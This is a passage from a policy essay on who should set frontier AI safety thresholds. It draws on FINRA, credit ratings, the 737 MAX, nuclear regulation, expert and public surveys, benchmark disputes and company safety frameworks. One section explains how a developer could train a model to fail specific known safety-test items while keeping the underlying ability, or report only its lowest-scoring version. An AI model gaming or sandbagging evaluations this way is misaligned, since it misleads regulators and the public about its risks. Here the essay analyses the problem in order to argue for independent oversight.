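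FINRA does punish firms through its ordinary procedures. In November 2026 it penalized Spartan Capital $3.18 million and suspended the firm's owner for two years, according to Kelly (2026), in *FINRA penalizes Spartan Capital $3.18 million, charges pre-IPO fraud, Reg BI violations*. Critics say it is too gentle with large firms. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said that some big brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. FINRA has also been relaxing its supervision. FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates* reports that FINRA will now examine some firms every six years instead of every four, and that it chose two outsiders with industry ties to review its enforcement. Other critics say FINRA has too much power. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls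 that the paper had earlier published an argument for abolishing such bodies as unaccountable private government, but concludes that a version for AI may be the best option available.

The Trump administration was considering such a version by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). An AI body would depend much more on each member's dues than FINRA does, because the industry has far fewer companies. Large brokerages pay FINRA more than small ones, but if its 3,200 members paid equal dues, each would supply about 0.03% of its budget, and FINRA could expel one with little financial effect. An AI body with five equal members would get 20% from each. That would make it much harder to act against a member, even with a majority of public governors, unless the law made the payments compulsory.

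### Credit ratings and the effect of who pays

A credit rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to default. Until around 1970, the agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, so each company chose and paid the agency that rated it. Each agency also set its own default rate for the top grade, AAA. Governments used these private grades in rules limiting how much risk banks and funds could take.

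In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012) examined how one leading credit rating agency applied its standard to 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debt divided into slices, with the safest slice last in line to take losses. The agency used a model to calculate how large the AAA slice of each pool could be, but it often approved a larger slice than the model calculated. It made the biggest adjustments where the model's figure was smallest. Pools with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down.

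The agency had a numerical limit and a model linking the evidence to it, which is what reformers want for frontier AI, but analysts still adjusted the result. Griffin and Tang's figures show that the agency departed from its standard, but not that fees were the reason. Analysts may have believed in good faith that the model was too pessimistic.

*Structured debt ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) compared ratings of mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities, controlling for differences between issuers and for many factors that affect the risk of default. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business, and the advantage was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom. The evidence is observational, so unmeasured differences in quality could explain part of the gap. But the pattern is what one would expect if agencies were lenient where leniency was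 most profitable and hardest for outsiders to detect. Tests of a frontier model for dangerous abilities are at least as hard for outsiders to check as ratings of complex bonds.

The results were very bad for investors. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that grade. Congress responded in 2010 by creating an SEC office to examine the rating agencies every year. The Senate had also voted for a board that would choose the agency for each complex deal in place of the issuer, but the final law replaced this with a study. The SEC never adopted the assignment system, and issuers still pay for most ratings. Competition among private AI assessors could make the same problem worse, since a developer that disliked one assessor's methods could hire another.

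Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organisations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. The ratings collapse supports him only indirectly, because the agencies were commercial graders and not a self-regulatory organisation. FINRA's history supports him more directly. Congress had to strengthen the public supervisor decades after creating the system, and even with that supervisor in place, critics doubt that FINRA is strict enough with the firms that fund it.

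### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

According to European guidance on the rule, regulators derived the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from the accident record and an admittedly arbitrary assumption. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe causes happened about once per million flight-hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it. Dividing one in ten million by 100 gives one in a billion for each failure.

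The FAA can't check every calculation in a new airliner. Under a system it created in 2005, it lets approved manufacturers choose employees to examine and certify designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer still pays them. Some form of delegation existed long before then, and flying became very safe while the FAA used it.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how aviation's approach could fail. Its new MCAS software could push the nose down automatically, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failures was still in force, but Boeing had classified an accidental activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. For a major failure, the guidance tolerates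 a probability of about one in 100,000 per flight-hour, which is 10,000 times higher. The important decision was therefore which limit applied, and that depended on the manufacturer's assumption about how pilots would behave.

Boeing had evidence against that assumption. The House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and called the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of such employees who replied reported possible undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

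In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gave the FAA power to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates work on certain critical systems. Congress still allowed delegation, presumably because the FAA would otherwise need a far larger staff. A frontier AI developer might similarly assume that its safeguards will stop most misuse, or that an amateur could not follow a model's instructions in a laboratory. If a regulator sets a strict limit but does not check such assumptions, it leaves much of the decision to the developer.

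### Nuclear power and INPO

The best case for industry involvement comes from nuclear power, where an industry body works alongside a public regulator but does not set the limit on public risk.

After consulting the public, the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986. For a person living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of such a death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a five in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so the goal is about one in two million a year. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to deaths from cancer. Nobody can measure such small risks directly, so NRC staff also use simpler measures, including a target of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Koessler and colleagues recommend the same order of reasoning for AI, starting with acceptable harm and deriving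 from it a quantity that engineers can work with. The NRC uses its goals to guide its rules, not as a pass mark for each plant.

The industry body is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators founded in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies' plants. It grades each plant on what the teams find and shares the grades privately with chief executives, who can see how they compare with their peers. A plant with poor grades may also pay more for insurance. INPO aims to push plants well beyond what the NRC requires.

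Joseph Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, explains why competitors agreed to this. After Three Mile Island, each operator believed that another accident anywhere could close the whole industry. He also describes how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO had complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but the owner had done little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticisms to the owner's board, and the company's top management changed. Peer pressure had much more effect once everybody had seen that the regulator would act.

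American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, largely because they spent less time shut down. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period and changes in electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to keep plants running.

INPO's visits and the NRC's inspections both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let the plant run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that they delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner expense. The NRC had clear goals and compulsory funding,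 but it still let a company's costs influence its decision in this case.

An AI version of INPO would lack some of the conditions that helped the original. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could help a company in another state run its reactors better without losing business. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They may all fear that one disaster would bring harsh rules for everyone, but a developer could also hope to gain customers from a rival's accident.

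### A comparison of nine industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues looked for a general pattern behind such cases. Their paper *Public vs Private Bodies*, presented at a 2024 conference on AI, ethics and society, compares nine auditing systems. These cover civil aircraft, radio devices, medical software, companies' annual reports, the rating of financial products, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

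The study scored each case on how uncertain and severe the risks were, how hard it was to check a company's claims, how sensitive the information was and how concentrated the market was. Some of the measures were crude, such as the number of Google News results for public concern and salaries for the rarity of an auditor's skills. The study then looked at who designed the audits, collected the evidence, judged it and supervised the auditors. Public bodies did more of this work where the risks and market concentration were high, as in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Private parties did more where there were many products to check and the harm was smaller, as with radio devices.

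Stein and colleagues use this pattern to derive a procedure for deciding who should audit. A government first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an independent auditor. It then asks who has the skills, access and staff to handle the volume of work, and chooses the kind of auditor that fits both answers. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings or could reveal ways to cause harm. Private auditors under public oversight could check a company's governance and most of its security, and could run standard benchmarks that need only the access a customer has.

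Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that this would take hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States. They based the estimate on an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and they expect staffing needs to grow with the industry. Many of the staff would have to be specialists. At the Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices itself, specialists make up more than 70% of auditing teams.

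The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether it works. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that a system will be effective if the auditor suits the conditions. This limitation matters because aviation counts as a case of heavy public involvement, yet the 737 MAX was still approved. The recommendation on benchmarks also needs qualifying, because a private firm may be able to run a benchmark and count the correct answers, but choosing one that stands for the ability to make a weapon is difficult and sensitive. Stein and colleagues expect both public and private bodies to help develop the tests, but they say much less about who should make the final choice or decide how much risk is acceptable.

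They also found that public bodies in several industries, including aviation and medical technology, began by doing much of the auditing themselves. This experience helped the public bodies write standard procedures, and private auditors could later take over some of the work. Stockbroking instead began with private regulators and came under stronger public control after failures. Starting with public auditors has an advantage for frontier AI, because an agency that has tested models itself can better recognise a poor private test.

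### Where the comparisons break down

The aviation limit began with an observed accident rate, and nuclear regulators had decades of data on pumps and valves even though meltdowns were rare. Frontier AI has a short history, so the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that 40 frontier models had each been in use for a year without causing a catastrophe. If the models were comparable and independent, the true risk could still be about 7% per model per year, because at that level of risk 40 clean years would occur about one time in 20. To show from experience alone that the annual risk per model was below one in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 clean years of use across all models.

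Aircraft engineers calculate the chance of rare failures instead of waiting for billions of hours of flight. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion. No one has a similar list of parts and failure rates for a language model. People who want to misuse a model will also look for its weak points and share what they find, so failures are unlikely to be independent. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, says that financial regulators at least know which kinds of risk they face, while AI is full of "unknown unknowns".

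Financial regulation also relies heavily on punishment and compensation after the event. A broker can repay a cheated customer, and FINRA can collect deposits towards future claims. Lawfare argues that some of the harms AI companies warn about would be irreversible and mostly impossible to compensate, so regulators must test models before release and be able to block them. Aviation and nuclear power are closer models for this than FINRA, because their regulators approve a design or a plant before anyone depends on it. But aircraft designs and nuclear plants change slowly, while a developer can alter a model or give it new tools after the test. The Council on Foreign Relations article therefore recommends certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single version of a model.

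AI evaluations would also need more secrecy than FINRA's examinations, which, the same article notes, have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI evaluation could produce a working method for attacking a power grid, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. The article proposes a small group with security clearances that would use government intelligence to improve the tests without writing them. The public would see ratings, the developer would receive its own detailed findings, and the most dangerous details would be classified. Nuclear regulators already protect sensitive information about plant security, so a public body can do this. It would be harder for an industry body, because its members would have to let a jointly funded organisation hold their rivals' secrets as well as the government's. Keeping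 more findings secret would also make it harder for outsiders to scrutinise the body as SLCG did FINRA, when it used FINRA's database to count the firms that seemed to exceed the threshold and asked why none had been restricted.

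## What experts say when asked

Frontier AI differs enough from stockbroking and aviation that their history leaves much to judgement. Researchers have therefore asked specialists about thresholds, and pollsters have asked the public. The answers can show where informed opinion lies and what people dispute, but they can't show which kind of body would perform better, because the experts who answered in 2024 had never seen a regulator or an industry body enforce a safety threshold on a frontier model.

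### Thresholds set by a third party

One expert survey appears to show strong support for having third parties, rather than developers, set risk thresholds. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts to judge 27 possible safety measures, including thresholds set by a third party. The share who agreed that such thresholds would reduce risk ranged from 51% to 78% across four risks: disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

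The experts judged whether the measure would work, not who should set the threshold. An expert could believe that a third party's threshold would reduce the risk of a biological attack and also that a developer's own threshold would reduce it more.

The question also didn't distinguish a public agency from an industry body, because Uuk and colleagues defined the third party as a standards body or a regulator. Both a standards committee full of company engineers and a public agency fit that definition, so two experts who disagreed about who should be in charge could both have said yes. Elsewhere in AI policy, "third party" often means an outside auditor, who usually applies a threshold that somebody else has chosen.

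The survey assumed a competent regulator. That is reasonable for comparing 27 measures, but it sets aside doubts about whether an agency could hire enough specialists.

The researchers tried out the questionnaire on 15 people and then invited 303 experts, of whom 76 replied. With so few replies, the percentages are weak evidence of what experts in general think. If 70% of the 76 agreed with a statement, that would be 53 people, and the share among everyone invited could be anything from 17% to 92%, depending on what the other 227 thought. Uuk and two co-authors also worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, which may have affected who chose to reply.

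### Who should set the thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts this question directly in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford University. In September and October 2024, they invited 379 experts and received answers from 166. Of those invited, 268 came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest were well-known AI researchers. Of the respondents who gave their sector, 26% worked in academia, 24% in the public sector, 22% in the private sector and 21% in civil society.

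The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Five were about who should set thresholds, and 126 to 128 people answered each.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
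| Panels of stakeholders | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements, experts gave the lowest rating to companies acting alone and the second lowest to letting companies start and governments take over later. The second approach is roughly what happens when a legislature waits while developers write their own frameworks.

The preference for panels is harder to interpret. The statement gave governments, AI companies, academics, civil society and affected people as examples of members, but did not specify who would appoint or pay them, how many seats the companies would have, or whether a developer would have to obey the result. Such a panel could be close to a public regulator if an agency convened it and could overrule it, or close to an industry body if the companies funded it and could ignore it.

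The word "solely" probably explains part of the low score for governments. An expert who wants a public agency to decide after consulting everyone could reasonably reject "solely by governments" and agree with the statement about panels. Other answers suggest that many respondents wanted government to have real power. They gave 1.46 to the statement that thresholds should be enforceable, explained in the questionnaire as enforcement by government authorities. They also wanted thresholds set with input from academics (1.43), civil society (1.28) and AI companies (1.12), and were less keen on input from the general public (0.66). A regulator with a duty to consult would be consistent with all of these answers.

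The statement about governments and companies was much more specific. Under it, governments would set outer bounds and give general guidance, and companies would set individual thresholds. This resembles the division of work that Koessler and colleagues described, but the experts were neutral about it on average. An average near zero can mean that experts were indifferent or that support and opposition balanced out. Indifference is more likely, because none of the five statements with the most varied answers, as listed by Schuett and colleagues, is about who should set thresholds.

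The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether a model has passed a threshold. When the statement also allowed unaccredited auditors, the rating fell to 0.46. The respondents evidently cared about accreditation, but the survey included no question about who should grant it. Uuk's definition of "third party" included regulators, whereas this survey listed state bodies separately, so the two results can't be combined as evidence of support for the same thing.

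### Where the experts split

The widest disagreement was over whether to define any thresholds by training compute. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). The same groups differed on whether to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08 against 0.70), which would let a public body control the developers' thresholds by setting an acceptable level of risk. Private-sector respondents were also less enthusiastic about requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). However, only about 25 people said they worked in the private sector, and many of them did not work for frontier developers.

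Respondents were also neutral (0.00) on whether unreliable risk estimates should rule out a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model above a risk threshold. They gave similar, lukewarm ratings to three ways of justifying a risk threshold: expert opinion (0.63), limits borrowed from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). So even if everyone accepted a panel, its members would start without an agreed method for choosing the threshold.

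Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that thresholds were. The OECD network is another possible source of bias. It brings together people from government, business, universities and civil society to advise on policy, and people who join such a network may be inclined to think that a similar group should decide.

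Other expert exercises reach similar conclusions but add little independent evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends setting thresholds through deliberation among many stakeholders. It drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and an online workshop in late 2024, though the participants did not necessarily endorse its conclusions. At least two participants had also answered the OECD survey, and Uuk attended as well. The field is small, and agreement between studies partly reflects the same people being asked again.

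*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continued. They judged developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies to be the most responsible for addressing the risks. This doesn't settle who should set safety thresholds, because the list includes every serious candidate and a developer can be responsible for making its model safe without having the right to decide how safe it must be.

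### Interviews about industry influence

In the OECD survey, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set received the second-highest rating, 1.54. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, examines how such influence works in the United States. The researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European or British policy specialists. The researchers sought a range of political views but did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

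Each interviewee first discussed what AI regulation should achieve and what the companies wanted. Wei then showed them a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most and whether any were missing. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently.

| Channel | Examples | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards certain harms, metrics and kinds of rule | 15 |
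| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Influence on academia | Funding research centres and supplying computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or publicising only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | Shaping the coverage that policymakers see | 7 |
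| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Flooding an agency with comments | 1 |

These counts show how often interviewees mentioned a channel, not how much it changed policy. The table may have prompted them to mention channels they would not have thought of themselves. Lobbying is also easier to notice than quiet obstruction, so a low count could mean a channel is rare or that it is well hidden.

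The interviews are most useful on agenda-setting, which includes the choice of benchmarks. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main measure of ethical AI, although it captures only a small part of the harm. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they have better data than anyone else in the room. A British think-tank specialist added that this turns a political question into a technical one and leaves out groups with a stake in the answer. Companies could influence a regulator in this way even if it formally controlled the tests, since it might be choosing from a list they had drawn up.

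Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Their main worry was weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which was Stigler's central concern. One of the three thought this concern hardly applied when a single training run can cost billions of dollars. The interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires a specific account of the public interest, and even this small group did not share one.

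None of the interviewees suggested that companies were trying to gain influence through the design of regulatory institutions. That no longer describes the industry well, since several leading developers were planning their own standards body by September 2026, though the plan is not necessarily an attempt at regulatory capture.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a darker view, describing the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, common methods include arguing that regulation stifles innovation and "elusion of law", the researchers' term for violations or contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. This idea of capture is broader than Carpenter and Moss's, and a company can break a copyright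 law without having influenced the people who wrote it. The gap between the two studies may therefore reflect different definitions as well as a change in the industry's behaviour.

### What the public says

The public knows less about the tests than experts do, but has at least as good a claim to say how much risk is acceptable. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight funded and ran a survey asking 1,690 American adults who should generally have the final say in "AI safety disputes between the government and AI companies". Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

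In the same poll, 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. This figure is probably higher than the 49% partly because the questions about particular regulations seem to have offered no "not sure" option. The 80% question was also about a system already found to pose a risk, which leaves out the harder issue of who decides that it does. Forty-three percent of respondents thought the rules that companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

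*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted a week earlier through opt-in online panels. Given a choice between "government-led" and "company-led" safety standards, 62% chose government, including 67% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans, and 24% chose companies. The institute generally paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which makes the result more convincing than a bare question would. But it offered no joint option, so voters could not choose anything like the panels the experts preferred. Support for federal oversight also varied with wording, from 59% to 78% across eight questions.

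A Fox News poll found voters more divided when the choice was between Congress and the tech industry. Men and voters over 65 leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own AI. Voters may prefer "government" in general to the politicians who would write the law.

People can also want the government in charge and expect it to do the job badly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 67% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the figure rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Confidence in a public regulator seems to depend partly on which party runs the government, so it is a poor guide to how well an agency would set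 thresholds. But a regulator under presidential control would still face that distrust, and about half the country might doubt its thresholds after every change of party.

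## The record of companies that choose their own tests and limits

Companies already choose many of the tests and nearly all of the limits, so they can be judged on their record. Distrust of government is not evidence that they would do the job better. The best-documented disputes concern benchmarks of general ability, but the same problems could arise with safety tests.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems announced by the research group Epoch AI in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI reported a record score on it for its o3 model, and at about the same time the public learned that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later gave the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 problems that Epoch was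 still finalising, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but received an answer only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. In an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch conceded that it should have insisted on being open with its contributors. It added that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train models on the problems.

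There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, and OpenAI staff denied using the problems to develop o3. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder. The public therefore had to trust the company that owned the test, had the answers and announced the result.

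OpenAI also paid for a useful set of hard problems, which are expensive to write. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. It could use the held-out set to check OpenAI's scores, and it promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the start in future. A funder with no model to test could have paid for the same problems without creating the conflict of interest.

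### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as an academic project in 2023, ranks models by visitors' votes. Each visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Software turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large developers had tested many private versions of a model at once and published only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

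Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each measured rating with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true one.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the effect was small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. On a chess-style rating scale, 11 points raise a model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 52%. Arena said that the figure of over 100 points came from a simulation in which Singh and colleagues had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. Its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and any provider could submit as many versions as the system had room for. Arena had helped Cohere, an AI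 company whose models compete on the site, to test nine models before release. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which they disclosed in the paper.

Arena is right that fresh votes correct for luck. But if the 27 versions really differ in how much Arena's voters like them, private testing helps the developer find the one they like best, and new votes will not remove that advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But it is a benefit only to the extent that voters' preferences match what makes a model useful to other people.

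Developers also get data from private testing and from having their models appear often on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 requests, with the answers graded by an AI model. The experiment shows that training on data from a similar source can double a score, but not how much a model's ranking on the Arena itself would improve.

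Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and, when a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It still publishes results only for models that the public can use, so developers can keep their unsuccessful attempts private.

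On a safety test, a developer would want the lowest score. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model, and a rule forbids releasing any that scores 50 points or more. If every version's true score is 55 and chance moves each result by about 3 points, the lowest result will be about 49 on average, so at least one version will usually pass. A regulator could prevent this by recording every attempt and judging them together.

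### Why held-out tests need an independent owner

Even an honestly run benchmark saturates when the best models answer almost everything correctly, because the scores can no longer show how far apart the models are or how far past a limit they have gone. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated by the time of its August 2026 risk report, which made the company noticeably less sure of its judgement that the risk was low. Someone has to keep writing harder tests, and for frontier models the companies have done much of this work.

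A test can also lose its value if its questions and answers enter a model's training data, since the model may then recall answers it could not have worked out. This would make the model look better than it is on an ordinary benchmark and more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge. A developer would not want its model to look dangerous, and if it knew the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail those specific ones without removing the underlying ability. It could also drop the versions that scored badly and submit another.

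Who owns a test matters as well as whether its questions are secret. Epoch wrote FrontierMath but could not share it freely or, at first, say who had paid for it. Arena controlled its own test but let developers decide which results the public saw. An owner of safety tests would need the right to keep questions from every developer, replace them when they stop being useful, log each attempt and publish the scores without permission.

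A private company could run the tests, but outsiders would have to trust it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts Chatbot Arena and the leaderboards of Scale AI, a data company, as private evaluation because each hides part of the process. If a test owner also sells services to the developers it ranks, it has much the same conflict of interest as the credit rating agencies had. Government testers avoid that conflict, though they may depend on developers for access to models.

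### From the Seoul commitments to company frameworks

Companies began to publish safety thresholds before governments asked for them. Anthropic released the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they had chosen them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments organised the summit but left each company to set its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that could include its home government.

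The practice spread quickly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared the policies of 12 companies. All 12 covered accountability and policy updates. Eight gave conditions for halting development, although that was the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments. Only seven covered elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Without it, a test may understate the model's abilities.

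The company usually makes the final decision itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a similar task to a group of company leaders, who recommend safeguards. Under laws that require companies to publish frameworks, the companies mostly still set their own thresholds.

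### Three definitions of the same danger

All three leading developers worry that AI could speed up AI research so much that new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them, but they define the point of danger differently. The table gives Google DeepMind's thresholds from the September 2025 version of its framework, which the company said define the most critical threats more sharply (Google DeepMind, 2025).

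| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |
| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
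| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI's own contribution, or full automation of the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

If AI tripled the speed of progress, Anthropic's threshold would probably apply and OpenAI's Critical threshold would not. Whether Google DeepMind's applied would depend on how its staff interpreted the word "substantially". Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic measures overall ability and OpenAI measures the time between generations. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, "High", which it defines as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Even so, nobody has explained why the same danger should begin at twice the normal speed for Anthropic and five times for OpenAI.

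Anthropic's definition is the most detailed but still hard to apply. It defines doubled progress as making two years' worth of progress in one year. If a normal year of larger computers and better methods multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not by itself double progress, because research can run into other limits. The company also has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

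*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's definition for similar reasons, objecting that the framework does not explain what makes a research scientist "superhuman". It also says that self-improvement was the only tracked danger with no outside evaluator in OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5, while CAISI and others had tested for biology and hacking risks. It concludes that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

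### How the limits changed

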